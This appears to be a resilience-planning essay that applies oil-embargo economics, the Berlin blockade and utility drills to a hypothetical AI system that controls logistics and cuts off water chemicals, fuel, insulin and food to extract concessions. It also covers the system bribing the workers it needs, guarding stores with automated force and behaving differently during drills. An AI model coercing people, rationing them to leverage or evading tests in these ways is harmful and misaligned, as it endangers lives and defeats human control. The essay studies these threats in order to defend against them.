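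The city can measure its endurance and time a practice rebuild, but it can only guess how long the coercer will persist. Each extra day of stock therefore helps a little, since the coercer might give up on that day, but it would be unwise for an assessor to depend on this.

### Reserves that work by hurting the seller

Economists began to model reserves as a bargaining tool after the oil embargo of 1973–74. In *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1977) model a cartel that sets a price, with an embargo as the extreme case in which the price is infinite. Consumers then buy what they want, and their government can buy extra to store. When the government later sells the stored goods, people need less from the cartel, so the cartel does best by charging less.

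In the simplest version, with two periods and a 5 per cent interest rate, stockpiling raises the first-period price 3.4 per cent above the ordinary monopoly price, and the second-period price falls 27.6 per cent below it. Consumers gain 7.7 per cent. The cartel also gains 6 per cent, because it sold them the stock.

If the game has no last period, the government never has to sell, because the cartel keeps its price low to avoid bringing the stock onto the market. But this requires a stockpile of more than thirty years' supply, which the government would need many decades to collect.

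The same paper has a less encouraging case, in which the cartel can commit to selling nothing in the second period unless the buyer stocks up now on its terms. At 5 per cent interest, the formulas give a price 31 per cent above the ordinary monopoly price, and the buyer gets a little over two-fifths of the benefit it would have had if storage were impossible. An AI system might commit more convincingly than a group of quarrelling oil states, perhaps by handing its orders to a program that it could not overrule. A city that fills its reserve from the party it fears could face this kind of offer.

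Ahn (2007), in *The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve and Cartel Deterrence*, asks how large a reserve would stop the oil cartel OPEC from ever cutting output to raise prices. The United States adds to its reserve every year as its economy grows. If OPEC cuts output, the United States releases enough oil to push the price down, and then both sides return to normal. The reserve must be large enough that OPEC would not prefer to endure the low prices until the reserve runs out and then withhold oil.

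Ahn's main estimate is 505 days of American oil consumption, around fifteen times what the reserve held at the time. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the estimate.

| Change in assumption | Reserve needed |
|---|---|
| None | 505 days |
| Embargoes cost OPEC seven times as much to organise | 338 days |
| Oil provides 10 per cent of OPEC's income, not 43 | 365 days |
| Only half of OPEC takes part | 394 days |
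| The rich countries pool their reserves | 409 days |
| OPEC cares less about the future | 499 days |
| Buyers and other producers adjust less to prices | 688 days |
| The economy does not grow | 753 days |

The yearly purchases that top up a reserve raise the oil price slightly. OPEC would lose that extra income if it broke the peace, so the purchases help deter it. A country that isn't growing has less topping up to do, and so less of this deterrent, which explains the last row.

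This deterrent would not work on an AI system that doesn't care what chemicals sell for. The system would lose nothing when the city opened its store, and the city would only use up its stock. Similarly, the row on oil income shows that OPEC needs less deterring when that income matters less to it, because it also gains less from a high price. If oil income did not matter at all, OPEC would have no reason to withhold oil, and the United States would have no way to punish it. So the model cannot describe a coercer that withholds goods to get something other than money. The model also fails if the coercer sets the refill rate, because the reserve would then shrink as a share of consumption until it was too small to threaten anyone.

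*The Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, a study for the US Department of Energy, uses a more general game in which the opponent chooses whether to impose an embargo, how severe to make it and how long to maintain it. The same game could be applied to a coercive AI system, but it would require values for what the system gains and loses, which nobody knows.

### Cutoffs that the reserve cannot prevent

Other models leave out deterrence and deal with how to live with the risk. *Embargo Threats and the Management of Emergency Reserves* (Bergstrom, Loury and Persson, 1985) studies a country that buys its stock at the world price and is too small to affect that price. Such a country can ignore how the seller responds to its purchases, but a city whose AI system places all the orders can't.

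Chaton, Creti and Villeneuve (2008), in *Storage and Security of Supply in the Medium Run*, come closer to the present problem, because their cutoff never ends. Gas traders know that supply could fail for good at any moment, without warning. They store gas if the likely jump in price would cover the interest and the warehouse costs. After the cutoff, the price climbs while the stock drains, until it is so high that people use only what still arrives. The stock runs out at that moment, since nobody pays to store something whose price has stopped rising. The longest protection that the traders' stock can give is

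(1/r) × ln[ λ/(r + λ) × (r × p₂ + s)/(r × p₁ + s) ]

where r is the interest rate, λ the yearly chance of the cutoff, s the yearly cost of storing one unit, p₁ the normal price and p₂ the price once the stock is gone.

Suppose the interest rate and the yearly chance of a cutoff are both 5 per cent, and a cutoff would eventually raise the price fourfold. If storage is free, the stock that traders hold lasts almost fourteen years. If storing a unit for a year costs 5 per cent of its normal price, the stock lasts four and a half years. At 10 per cent, traders store nothing. They may also store nothing if they expect the government to cap prices in a crisis, as governments tend to do. A city therefore can't rely on traders to hold its reserve.

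This model works without assuming that a coercer cares about revenue only because it has no coercer. The chance of a cutoff stays the same whatever people store, and nothing prevents the traders from stocking up beforehand.

Bahel (2011), in *Optimal management of strategic reserves of nonrenewable natural resources*, models an oil importer that faces embargoes that start and stop unpredictably. The importer can pay for research into a substitute that would free it from the threat, and its incentive to do so grows as its reserves run down. That makes sense if the embargo might end at any time, because a country with large reserves can wait. Waiting is a mistake against a coercer that can sustain the cutoff, since the waterworks would be too late even if it started work on a substitute on the first day.

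The waterworks would do better to start making its own disinfectant on a small scale, years before it is needed. In *Embargo Threat, Learning and Departure from Comparative Advantage*, Arad and Hillman consider a good that a country could make at home but might lose to an embargo. Making some of it now teaches producers to make it more cheaply later. The waterworks might therefore run its disinfectant machine one week a month, even while bought chlorine costs less.

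### What a coercer with nothing to lose can extract

Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, models a country that threatens a trade crisis to get a concession from another. The two sides bargain and split the difference:

Concession = ½ × (defender's loss − coercer's loss)

Loss means the political pressure each side would feel during the crisis from shortages at home and lost sales abroad. The coercer makes the threat only if the answer is above zero. Kranz also assumes a norm against giving in, so the defender's supply can fall by some share before the shortage creates any pressure.

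Suppose a city normally uses 100 truckloads a week, its people would accept as few as 80, and 60 would still arrive in a cutoff. The city's loss is then 20. Suppose also that the coercer gets a concession worth half the difference between the city's loss and the coercer's. It gets nothing if it also loses 20, 6 if it loses 8, and 10 if it loses nothing. A coercer that loses nothing can therefore profit from any shortage people are unwilling to accept.

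The city can prevent this by securing 80 truckloads that the coercer cannot stop. In the endurance formula, independent inflow then matches rationed use, so the stock never runs out. Sixty could also be enough if the city had a stronger norm against yielding, because in this model such a norm can substitute for secure supply. A norm costs less than warehouses, but its strength is hard to judge until people are hungry.

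Kranz's model hardly accounts for stockpiles because it leaves out time. With thirty days of supplies, the city would lose nothing for a month and 20 after that, but the formula does not measure what that month is worth. Kranz also assumes that a concession ends the crisis. An AI system that won more computing power, or a promise not to replace it, would be stronger the next time it made a threat, so the formula understates what the city gives up by conceding.

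### The Berlin blockade

In June 1948, after a dispute over a new currency, the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, without announcing when it would reopen them. The sectors lay about a hundred miles inside the Soviet occupation zone. By the usual account, their roughly two million people had enough food for about 36 days and enough coal for about 45.

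The air corridors stayed open, and Britain and the United States began to fly supplies in. AlliiertenMuseum's *The Berlin Airlift 1948/49* gives the daily minimum as 4,500 short tons at first and 5,000 from the autumn. Aircraft brought 268 tons on 28 June and first passed the minimum on 12 August, with 4,724. If deliveries had risen evenly between those dates, the shortfall would have been about 90,000 tons, or twenty days' supply. The city had more than that in store, but the margin was smaller than this estimate suggests, because 12 August was a single good day and the city also needed the right mix of cargo.

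The opening stock lasted just long enough for people to build another route. West Berliners also cut their use sharply, living on about 1,800 calories a day, and the Soviets supplied electricity only between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., according to the UK Government's *Coal, Calories and Candy Bombers* (2018). More than two-thirds of the airlift's cargo was coal. By spring, the aircraft sometimes brought in more in a day than road, rail and water had before the blockade.

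Meanwhile, the Western powers ran their own blockade, which stopped coal, steel and other goods from western Germany reaching the Soviet zone, whose factories needed them. In Kranz's terms, the airlift reduced the defender's loss and the counter-blockade raised the coercer's. Historians can't cleanly separate the two effects, but the agreement that reopened the routes on 12 May 1949 also lifted the Western restrictions that day, which suggests that they mattered to the Soviet government. The AlliiertenMuseum also credits the airlift's good publicity with helping to end the Soviet blockade.

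William Stivers argued in a 1997 article that the blockade was incomplete, and that West Berliners got a good deal of food and fuel from the surrounding Soviet zone. The Soviets also offered them ration cards in East Berlin. According to the UK Government, only 20,000 people accepted, or about one in a hundred. An AI system could make a separate offer to each household, perhaps a week's groceries for a vote or a password, and raise it for anyone who refused.

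The Berlin airlift worked because the Soviets could have stopped it only by attacking aircraft, at the risk of war with a country that had atomic bombs. They never seriously challenged the air corridors. An AI system that scheduled aircraft maintenance, fuel deliveries and air traffic control could have grounded the flights without attacking them. A city that counts on outside help should check who or what would control its dispatch.

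### Did West Berlin's reserve deter anyone?

The airlift continued until the end of September 1949 to build up stocks in case the Soviets closed the routes again. West Berlin then kept a reserve until the end of the Cold War, officially enough for about 180 days. That is more than three times as long as the airlift took to reach its first target.

In July 1959 the Manchester Guardian's correspondent, quoted in Papers Past's *Berlin Prepared To Survive Blockade*, reported that West Berlin had enough food and raw materials for eight to ten months, at 2,900 calories a day, and more than three million tons of coal. The city could make all its own electricity and drinking water, but it could dispose of only a fifth of its sewage. The rest flowed into East Germany, which could have stopped it. Officials planned to treat the sewage with chemicals and release it into open waterways.

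Reavis (1990), in *Thaw May End Berlin Stockpiles*, reports more than 350,000 tons of food in store, along with medical goods, newsprint and spare parts for the underground railway. The food would have given some 2.1 million people about 0.9 kilograms each a day for 180 days, so the official figure is believable. The reported cost was $120 million a year, or less than $60 a person. The food had to be replaced regularly, and one heap of coal caught fire by itself after ten years without trouble.

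In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin and threatened to hand control of the access routes to East Germany, which built the Wall in 1961. Yet nobody blockaded the city again. The reserve may have deterred a second blockade, but fear of nuclear war, East Germany's need for West German trade, or the memory of an airlift that had embarrassed Moscow would explain its absence equally well. East German officials still held up traffic on the routes from time to time, so the reserve did not stop minor harassment.

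The reserve meant that a blockade could no longer succeed quickly. A blockade in 1948 might have forced a decision within weeks. By 1959 it would have taken most of a year, and the West would have had that long to respond. West Berlin's planners could also assume that the rest of the world would still be producing food and coal, but planners preparing for an AI system that ran supply in many countries could not.

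### Can denial go on without force?

A coercer that runs logistics controls schedules, vehicles and software. This does not stop farmers from planting potatoes, mechanics from mending pumps or neighbours from trading eggs for diesel. Hungry people will also break into warehouses. On this view, a coercer that wants to keep supplies from people must eventually guard those supplies by force and defeat anyone who resists.

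Postwar Berlin is some evidence that people can trade without a currency they trust. Before the blockade, about a third of the economy in the American and British sectors ran on barter. People may live poorly that way, though, since rations in parts of Germany fell as low as 900 calories a day.

The argument is strongest for goods that are already nearby. People can break into a grain shed at the edge of town, but if the grain is in a port 800 kilometres away, the coercer only has to leave it there. Electricity and telephone service are harder still, because people would have to seize the equipment and know how to run it. An assessor can mark which essentials people could simply take, which for most cities is probably a few days' food.

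Time is the main difficulty. People die after about three days without water and after a month or two without food. Winter wheat sown in October ripens the following summer, so a town that starts farming when its shops empty needs stored food for most of a year. Cutting off supplies for three months would be enough to coerce a city with one month's food, and the coercer might not need to physically attack anyone.

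Over several years, the AI would probably need force to keep its hold on people, as some argue. Survivors would farm and trade, and the AI would lose that hold if it did nothing to stop them. Its power is greatest between the day the stockpile runs out and the day the first new supply arrives, which is one more reason to close that gap.

The coercer might also use force through institutions that people built for other purposes. When a crowd breaks into a warehouse, the police come because an alarm goes off and a register shows who owns the building. An AI system that ran the alarms, the register and the police dispatch could have human officers protect its stores without threatening anyone. Officers could refuse, and those with hungry children probably would. In 1984 thousands of British police kept the pits open for working miners, but they did so because ministers wanted it. If cameras,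 automatic gates and armed drones guarded the stores, the system would not need officers' cooperation.

Strictly speaking, that is force, so the claim that denial needs force still holds. But it is less reassuring once force is automatic and takes little effort. People can still make the guarding harder by spreading stock and food growing among households. This is harder to manage than one depot, but it would also be much harder to police, because a few machines can guard a depot but not a million gardens and sheds.

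### What the coercer needs to keep going

An AI system also needs supplies. Gruetzemacher lists five things it needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Some of these might be enough to keep it running in a single region.

The things an AI system depends on run out at very different speeds. AI Impacts estimates that specialised AI chips last five to seven years, and points out that only a few firms can do each step of making them, with much of the know-how in engineers' heads. Losing access to new chips would still weaken the system slowly. If its chips are of mixed ages and last six years, it loses about a sixth of its computing power in the first year. A city without food would give in long before then. Electricity is more urgent, because a data centre needs it constantly and somebody has to keep repairing the grid.

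The system could cut off food to most people and still feed the workers it needs. It might keep the shops open in the towns where grid crews live and empty them elsewhere. AI Impacts discusses whether a system might enslave or persuade the workers it depends on, and thinks this would be hard because there are so many of them and they are so scattered. Paying them in food is simpler for a system that controls the supply.

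This is a reason to put part of the reserve in the homes of grid engineers and technicians. A crew with three months' food can refuse to work, much as workers from other unions refused to take supplies across the British miners' picket lines in 1972. The refusal increases the daily harm to the coercer and so reduces how long it is willing to hold out, as the Western counter-blockade did with the Soviets. Refusing to work would also black out the crew's neighbours, so they need reserves too.

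Robots could remove this leverage. An AI Impacts post argues that robots alone are not enough, because the system would also need the skills to use them, and would have to test that it could run the whole chain before risking its survival on it. People would notice a machine practising chip-making more easily than they would notice hidden intentions. One reader objected that the post never considers the AI system's perspective and so misses partial solutions. The objection has some force. A system that needed to survive but did not care about the world economy might manage with one data centre, a solar farm and a shed of spare parts, which would take far fewer skills than the post describes.

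Each year, an assessor could count the jobs that the system still needs people to do. As robots take over repairs, the system can wait longer, so the same reserve gives less protection. Gruetzemacher suggests two measures that would slow this down. Robots could need regular cryptographic permission from equipment that people control, with the requirement enforced in the robots' hardware. Power plants could keep physical shutdown switches that nobody can override through a network.

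### Whether resilience deters

Gruetzemacher argues that resilience can itself deter a hostile system. It makes a takeover harder to plan, because more of the steps might fail. It also makes the threat of a shutdown credible. Suppose a city that switched off the power and networks would have to live on its own stocks for 60 days. The system could safely assume that the city would never do this if it had 15 days of water, but not if it had 75.

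Deterrence is the part of the embargo models that carries over. OPEC would fear a release of oil because it would lose money. An AI system would lose nothing when a city opened its store, but it would lose a great deal if people used the time to turn it off. The reserve deters the system by letting people manage without its resupply and repair for long enough to do that.

There is no direct evidence that a stockpile would deter an AI system. Oil economists have lacked such evidence too, and Chaton and colleagues point out that a well-known 1981 model simply assumed that larger reserves make embargoes less likely. Deterrence requires a system that plans and has something to lose, so it does nothing to prevent a malfunction. Gruetzemacher accepts that even a system that plans may take large risks if it expects its owners to replace it soon.

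A reserve is worth having even if it deters nobody, because stored food also helps in a flood or a war. That benefit doesn't depend on guessing an AI system's goals. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that societal resilience gets less attention than any other defence against the risks of AI.

### Reserves that the coercer can see

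The coercer has a reason to act early while a store is filling, because its advantage shrinks as the store grows. If the waterworks went from 30 days of chemicals to 90 by adding one day's supply a week, the orders would give the AI system more than a year's notice, and it might be processing them itself. Ahn worried that OPEC might start a price war if it saw the United States buying billions of barrels, so he suggested setting aside oil still in the ground, with the wells and pipes ready to release it. The city could do something roughly similar by arranging by telephone for a supplier to keep extra drums in his own yard.

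An early squeeze can be better for people than a late one. If they are handing over more control every year, they have more planners, manual valves and suppliers outside the system now than they will in five years. An early threat also exposes the system while people can still replace it. But this helps only if they can survive the squeeze, so the first purchases should cover water and basic food and arrive quickly.

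A coercer might prefer to cut supplies slowly. In Kranz's model, a shortage that people will tolerate creates no pressure, so the coercer gains no concession. But it can still empty a store, as slightly smaller orders could run down the waterworks' chemicals in half a year without the plant ever going short. Managers who behaved like the country in Bahel's model would feel the most urgency about a substitute only when the stock was low. So besides a minimum stock level that triggers a telephone order, the waterworks needs a written rule that an unexplained fall of, say, three tonnes starts the rebuild, even if the system gives a reason for it.

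The city also has to decide how much to reveal. A secret reserve deters nobody, but a coercer can work out how long to wait from a published figure, as Iran could from the monthly oil statistics in 2026. West Berlin said it could last for months but kept the contents of its reserve secret. This is mostly impossible if the coercer keeps the inventory, though people can still hide what they bought and counted without it. Secrecy matters less for a city whose reserve will outlast its rebuild, because a coercer that knows the exact figures learns only that waiting won't work. A city whose reserve is too short should keep the number to itself and work on the rebuild.

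## Work through one example and test it

A city can only tell whether its reserve is too short by doing the sums for everything its people cannot go without. Here is the whole assessment for a region of 500,000 people. The region is imaginary, and so is every figure about it, although the figures are roughly the right size for a rich country. These invented assumptions apply throughout:

- An AI system places the region's orders, runs its big warehouses and schedules its lorries. On day 0 it stops all deliveries and makes a demand.
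- The grid stays up.
- People understand at once what is happening, and they start rationing and rebuilding the same day.
- Crews can move any stock they can reach.

### Four essentials

The records show 320 tonnes of water-treatment chemicals, and the region normally uses 10 tonnes a day. But 110 tonnes are in a depot where only the AI system can find or release a given drum. That leaves 210 tonnes, or 21 days at normal use. If people cut their water use to 70 per cent, the plants need 7 tonnes a day and the chemicals last 30 days. If a local works also made 5 tonnes a day, the stock would shrink by only 2 tonnes a day and last 105 days. If the works made 7 tonnes a day, the stock would last indefinitely.

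The region has no such works yet, so its endurance is 30 days. People would need 90 days to find and connect another source.

Normal diesel use is 500,000 litres a day, and the recorded stock is 10 million litres. Of that, 5.6 million litres are in a terminal where the AI system runs the pumps and valves, and another 0.4 million lie too low in the tanks to pump out, which leaves 4 million that people can use. A quarter of normal use, or 125,000 litres a day, would keep ambulances, food lorries and farms going. A small haulier who takes orders by telephone brings in 25,000 litres a day, so the stock shrinks by 100,000 litres a day and lasts 40 days. Reopening a disused port terminal would take 60 days, so the stock would run out 20 days too early.

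About 7,000 people inject insulin, and together they use 280 vials a day. Of the 14,000 vials on record, 5,600 are in a wholesaler's robotic cold store and 1,400 have expired, which leaves 7,000. Rationing can do little, because people with type 1 diabetes die without insulin. If doctors moved some people with type 2 diabetes to other drugs, use might fall by 10 per cent, and the 7,000 vials would last 28 days. Finding a foreign manufacturer outside the AI system's control, and cold transport for its insulin, would take 120 days.

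The region has 40 days of food on record. Ten days' worth is in automated warehouses and two days' worth would spoil before anyone could share it out, which leaves 28 days' worth. People live on 80 per cent of normal consumption, and nearby farms supply 30 per cent of normal without the system's help. The stockpile has to cover the remaining 50 per cent, so it lasts 56 days. The cutoff starts in spring, when new crops need 150 days. If it started in autumn, they would need most of a year.

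| Essential (all figures invented) | On record, days of normal use | Usable, days of normal use | Ration | Independent inflow | Endurance | Rebuild time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 32 | 21 | 70% | None | 30 days | 90 days |
| Diesel | 20 | 8 | 25% | 5% | 40 days | 60 days |
| Insulin | 50 | 25 | 90% | None | 28 days | 120 days |
| Food | 40 | 28 | 80% | 30% | 56 days | 150 days |

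Every line fails. Insulin runs out first. Only one person in seventy needs it, but the whole region would face the demand within four weeks. The food figure is also too optimistic, because food moves by lorry and the lorries stop on day 40.

Part of the shortfall is easy to fix. If people learned to work the valves at the automated terminal by hand, they would have 9.6 million litres of diesel, enough for 96 days, and the rebuild takes 60. They would need some training and a set of keys. Taking back control of the food warehouses from the AI system would similarly add 20 days of food.

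### The same money, spent twice

Suppose the region has £3 million for chemicals. It could double the usable stock to 420 tonnes, which would last 60 days, or build a works that makes 5 tonnes a day, mostly from salt, which would make the existing stock last 105 days. Only the works outlasts the 90-day rebuild. The equal cost of the two options is also invented, and is probably the assumption furthest from real prices.

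Doubling the stock doubles endurance, whatever the ration. Building a works also doubles endurance if the works makes half of what people draw each day, and more than doubles it if the works makes more than half. The region draws 7 tonnes a day under rationing, so a works has to make more than 3.5 tonnes a day to beat the extra stock. Without rationing, the region would draw 10 tonnes a day, the works would cover exactly half, and supplies would last 42 days with either choice. With rationing, splitting the money evenly between the two gives 70 days if half a works costs half as much, which is less than building the full works gives.

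There are still good reasons to buy the stock:

- If the rebuild took 60 days or less, both choices would last long enough, and drums can't break down.
- If the works sat idle until the crisis, each day it took to start would cost two and a half days of endurance. After 18 days' delay the extra stock would be better, and after 30 the works would be useless, because the chemicals would already be gone.
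- If the salt came by lorry and the diesel ran out on day 40, the works would stop and the chemicals would last 59 days, slightly less than with the doubled stock.

The decision is much easier for insulin, because no region could build an insulin factory for £3 million. The region needs 23,240 more vials for its stock to last 120 days. At an illustrative price of £20 each, they would cost about £465,000. Patients would use the whole enlarged stock within 108 days in normal times, so none of it need expire. The region would have to keep the vials in cold storage that people can open.

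The region needs 75 days' worth of food in store to last 150 days, and opening the automated warehouses would bring its stock to only 38. The missing 37 days' worth is about 12,500 tonnes of wheat, or £2.5 million at an invented price of £200 a tonne. Insulin and food together would cost just under £3 million, about the same as the chemical works. Buying only the insulin and food, or only the chemical works, would leave the coercer something to withhold, so the region needs about £6 million to cover both.

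### Change one assumption at a time

Suppose the region builds the works. The table makes one assumption about chemicals worse at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Endurance | Time it must last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 days | 90 days |
| The usable stock is a tenth smaller | 95 days | 90 days |
| The rebuild takes a tenth longer | 105 days | 99 days |
| The works makes a tenth less | 84 days | 90 days |
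| The works starts ten days late | 80 days | 90 days |
| People use a tenth more than the ration | 78 days | 90 days |
| Nobody realises for ten days that it is a cutoff | 65 days | 100 days |

The last row is by far the worst because people use chemicals at the full rate for ten days while the works is switched off and the rebuild hasn't started. A rule that treats two missed deliveries as a cutoff would have no downside except some embarrassment over false alarms.

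The next figure to test is the ration. With the works running, the stock has to cover only the small difference between what people use and what the works makes, so a tenth more use cuts endurance by a quarter. With a doubled stock and no works, the same increase would cut it by only a tenth. The works is still the better choice here, but its 105 days are much less certain than the 60 days from drums. People also find it easier to save water for a week than for three months, so the ration is the hardest figure to test.

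### Five tests

The other figures can all be measured. Each test below replaces one or more guesses in the sum.

| Test | What to measure | Figure it checks | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the automated system off | Time until people notice, and until each service runs by hand | The delay before people act | Plans and telephone lists that exist only online; doors that lock when the system stops |
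| Count the stock by hand | Usable goods as a share of the record | Usable stock | Expired goods, empty boxes, drums in the wrong place |
| Open a store and deliver a load | Hours from request to arrival; tonnes per crew per day | How much people can move | Missing keys, a forklift that needs a login, no driver |
| Refill one essential from an independent source | Days from telephone call to delivery; the amount that arrives | Independent inflow and delivery time | A supplier, haulier or bank that uses the same system |
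| Restart equipment from offline records | Hours until it runs; everything the crew had to ask for | Rebuild time | Spares that don't fit, a manual for an older pump, a backup that won't load |

Testing should start with one depot for a morning and expand to several days across the region, while hospitals and pharmacies keep their normal supplies. Someone should time each step with a watch and record the times for each building, because an average can hide a clinic that nobody reached. An organiser can also put a false entry in the stock list to see whether the crew catches it.

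The AI system may behave differently if it knows a drill is coming. It could deliver everything perfectly that week, or learn from the results which depots people can't run. Planners can arrange the drill by telephone, pick the depot at random that morning, and keep the results on paper.

### What real drills have found

The fullest published results come from American military bases. Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre run by MIT, has disconnected 33 bases from the grid since 2018, for up to 15 hours at a time and with little warning to the people there. *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases*, from MIT News, reports that backup batteries failed or ran down, shutting off phones and computers. Some generators stopped because nobody had serviced or refuelled them, and others supplied only part of a building. Computer rooms overheated because the air conditioning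 wasn't on the emergency circuit. In one hangar, the water pressure dropped just as a switch reset, which set off the fire-suppression foam.

During the exercise, parents had to find childcare while doing their jobs, because Defence department guidance restricts generators at some daycare centres. Planning was useful even before the exercise began, since it brought together people who depended on each other but had never spoken. Congress now requires each service to hold at least five such exercises a year until 2032.

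A 15-hour drill is too short to test a generator properly, though. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, an analysis from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, finds that a single well-maintained unit has only an 80 per cent chance of running through a two-week outage. If breakdowns come at a steady rate, that unit has a 99 per cent chance of lasting 15 hours, so nearly all the units that would fail within a fortnight would pass the drill. Only about half of all such units would reach day 40 without a breakdown. An assessor should have at least one generator run for a week or more, with the crew that would have to repair it.

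Linking generators helps far more than making each one as reliable as possible. *Impact of Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability on Microgrids and Building-Tied Systems* compared separate generators at each building with a microgrid, a small local network that lets generators share the load. The separate generators had at most a 20 per cent chance of keeping every building powered for two weeks, while the microgrid had at least a 93 per cent chance. The region would need to check who runs the software that shares out the load.

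In February 2025 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania tested whether their power grids could run without Russia, a possible coercer. For decades the grids had run in step with Russia's and relied on it to manage their frequency (Lithuania's Ministry of Energy, *Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia successfully disconnected from the Russian electricity grid*). On 8 February they disconnected and ran on their own for about a day before joining the continental European grid. Operators switched generators on and off to see whether the frequency held. A unit at Elektrėnai in Lithuania also dropped out unexpectedly, but supply stayed stable (AST, *Frequency stability tests in the Baltic countries have been successful*). The Council of the EU (2025) reports that consumers noticed nothing.

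This is the best recent evidence that a whole region can cut itself off from a party it distrusts without blackouts. But the three countries had prepared through dozens of projects, had given Russia seven months' notice, and could choose the day. AST, the Latvian grid operator, reported generation of about 3,200 MW and consumption of about 3,400 MW in the last hour, so about 200 MW probably came from neighbouring countries. A coercive AI might also run those countries' grids.

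### Water plants in 2026

On 8 July 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency held a national drill called "A Day without SCADA". SCADA is the software utilities use to monitor and control distant equipment. The drill asked water utilities to imagine losing the internet, email and telephones, and to list the gaps they found (EPA (2026)). It lasted two hours, and a utility could take part by practising manual operation at its own plant or by joining a tabletop discussion. A discussion can reveal gaps in what staff know, such as where the valve key is, but not faults in the equipment, such as a valve that has rusted shut.

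Real attacks soon provided a harder test. On 30 July the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) warned that attackers were getting into the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Some systems had lost pressure or flooded. The harm to each utility depended partly on whether its staff could switch to manual operation. CISA reported that attackers had changed passwords to lock operators out, and that people in some places had to boil their water while staff ran plants by hand for long periods.

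Recovery depended on offline copies. In Minnesota, plants that could restore from clean backups recovered within hours, according to a guest column in Water Online (2026). Its author was arguing for better security products, but the point about backups holds whichever products a plant uses.

How many utilities would pass is uncertain. *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management* (Parsons, 2025) reports a 2024 survey in which 61 per cent of water facilities had tested manual operation and confirmed that it worked. The other 39 per cent couldn't do it or weren't sure. The true share that can may be lower than 61 per cent, because people who answer a survey about industrial security probably think about it more than most. The survey summary also doesn't say how long the tests lasted, so the 61 per cent may include plants that ran by hand for only an hour.

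Undocumented equipment can spoil a drill that seems to go well. CISA warned that installers had left undocumented mobile modems on some controllers, so a plant that unplugs every cable it knows about may still be online. In Juneau, Alaska, a water system run by a team of three had about 50 remote sites, but nobody had written down how they communicated, and two or three veteran operators held most of the knowledge (WaterISAC's *How a Three-Person Team Closed OT Visibility Gaps at Juneau’s Water Utility*). A useful variation is to run the restart test without the most experienced operator. The crew should begin from a printed plan, which WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) tells utilities to keep offline.

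The drill should practise making decisions as well as operating valves. Dominic Kendal-Ward of the Co-op told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the most valuable part of the Co-op's rehearsals had been settling how people would make decisions under pressure, because no one can predict which system will fail. In the imaginary region, someone needs the authority to declare a cutoff on day two.

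### An ageing oil reserve with no target size

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has examined the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in much the same way. GAO's *Energy Security* (2026), published in May and released in June, describes the reserve before most of the year's emergency release.

In December 2025 the reserve held 413 million barrels, but more than a quarter of that was unavailable because one of the four sites was shut for construction and some caverns elsewhere were out of use. That left at most 310 million usable barrels. The reserve could release oil at 61 per cent of its design rate and take it in at 56 per cent of the design rate for refilling. Commercial pipelines and terminals have little spare capacity, which could limit deliveries further.

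The filling rate matters because the current release will leave only about 243 million barrels, as Occhino reported in October. The caverns can hold about 680 million in practice. At December's rate of 440,000 barrels a day, refilling them would take two years and eight months, even if Congress paid for all the oil. With the closed site back in service, it would still take nearly two years. The designers made the reserve to empty about six times faster than it fills, which works for a single interruption but poorly for repeated ones.

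Much of the trouble comes from putting off maintenance. The Department of Energy, which runs the reserve, estimates the reserve's backlog of major repairs at about $230 million, and has spent an average of just over $11 million a year on such work since 2014. At that pace, the existing backlog alone would take about twenty years to clear. GAO counts 16 major equipment failures since 2013, and officials said they were holding the place together with "Band-Aids". A $1.4 billion renewal project ran late and dropped one site. At another, contractors fitted new valve controls so high that nobody can work them by hand without a ladder. Running the site without power would quickly reveal this problem, which an inspector reading the inventory would miss.

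The department also never formally evaluated its release of 180 million barrels in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, although it had evaluated much smaller test sales. Officials told GAO they had been too busy. The oil was released at about a million barrels a day, a little over a fifth of the design rate, and staff had to keep making emergency repairs to manage even that. Within a few weeks of getting through a real shortage, a region should write down what failed, while people still remember.

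GAO says the reserve has met every order to release oil so far, so these warnings concern future orders. The deeper problem is that nobody has decided how much oil the reserve should hold. Engineers can't sensibly choose pumps for it when that amount might double or halve. The department finished its last long-term review in 2016. GAO advised Congress in 2018 to set a target, and still listed that advice as open in February 2026. The administration wanted to fill the reserve completely, while existing law required it to sell about 93 million barrels by 2031.

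Congress has a harder time sizing its petroleum reserve than the imaginary region has sizing its stockpiles. The United States now exports more petroleum than it imports, so its reserve mainly softens price shocks, which have no rebuild time on which to base the reserve's size. In 1979 GAO called the best size extremely difficult to determine. The region can multiply the rebuild time by the daily net draw. For chemicals, it needs 630 tonnes without the works (90 days times 7 tonnes) and 180 tonnes with it. Anyone can count the drums to check whether the region has enough.

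### Putting the results back into the sum

Suppose the region builds the works and tests everything a year later. The figures here are also invented. The hand count finds that 15 of the 210 tonnes of chemicals have expired. The works makes only 4.5 tonnes a day, because one pump has failed and the spare doesn't fit. The remaining 195 tonnes now shrink by 2.5 tonnes a day and last 78 days, which is 12 days less than the rebuild takes.

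The region could close the gap by buying either 30 tonnes of chemicals or the right pump. With the pump, the works would return to 5 tonnes a day and the remaining 195 tonnes would last 97 days, a week longer than the region needs. It should probably buy both, because a heatwave or a week of lax rationing would use up that margin.

The test order for insulin goes worse because the foreign manufacturer takes orders only through software that the AI system runs. The 120-day rebuild was therefore never possible. The region has bought its 23,240 extra vials and can last 120 days, but nobody can say how many vials would be enough until someone finds another manufacturer.
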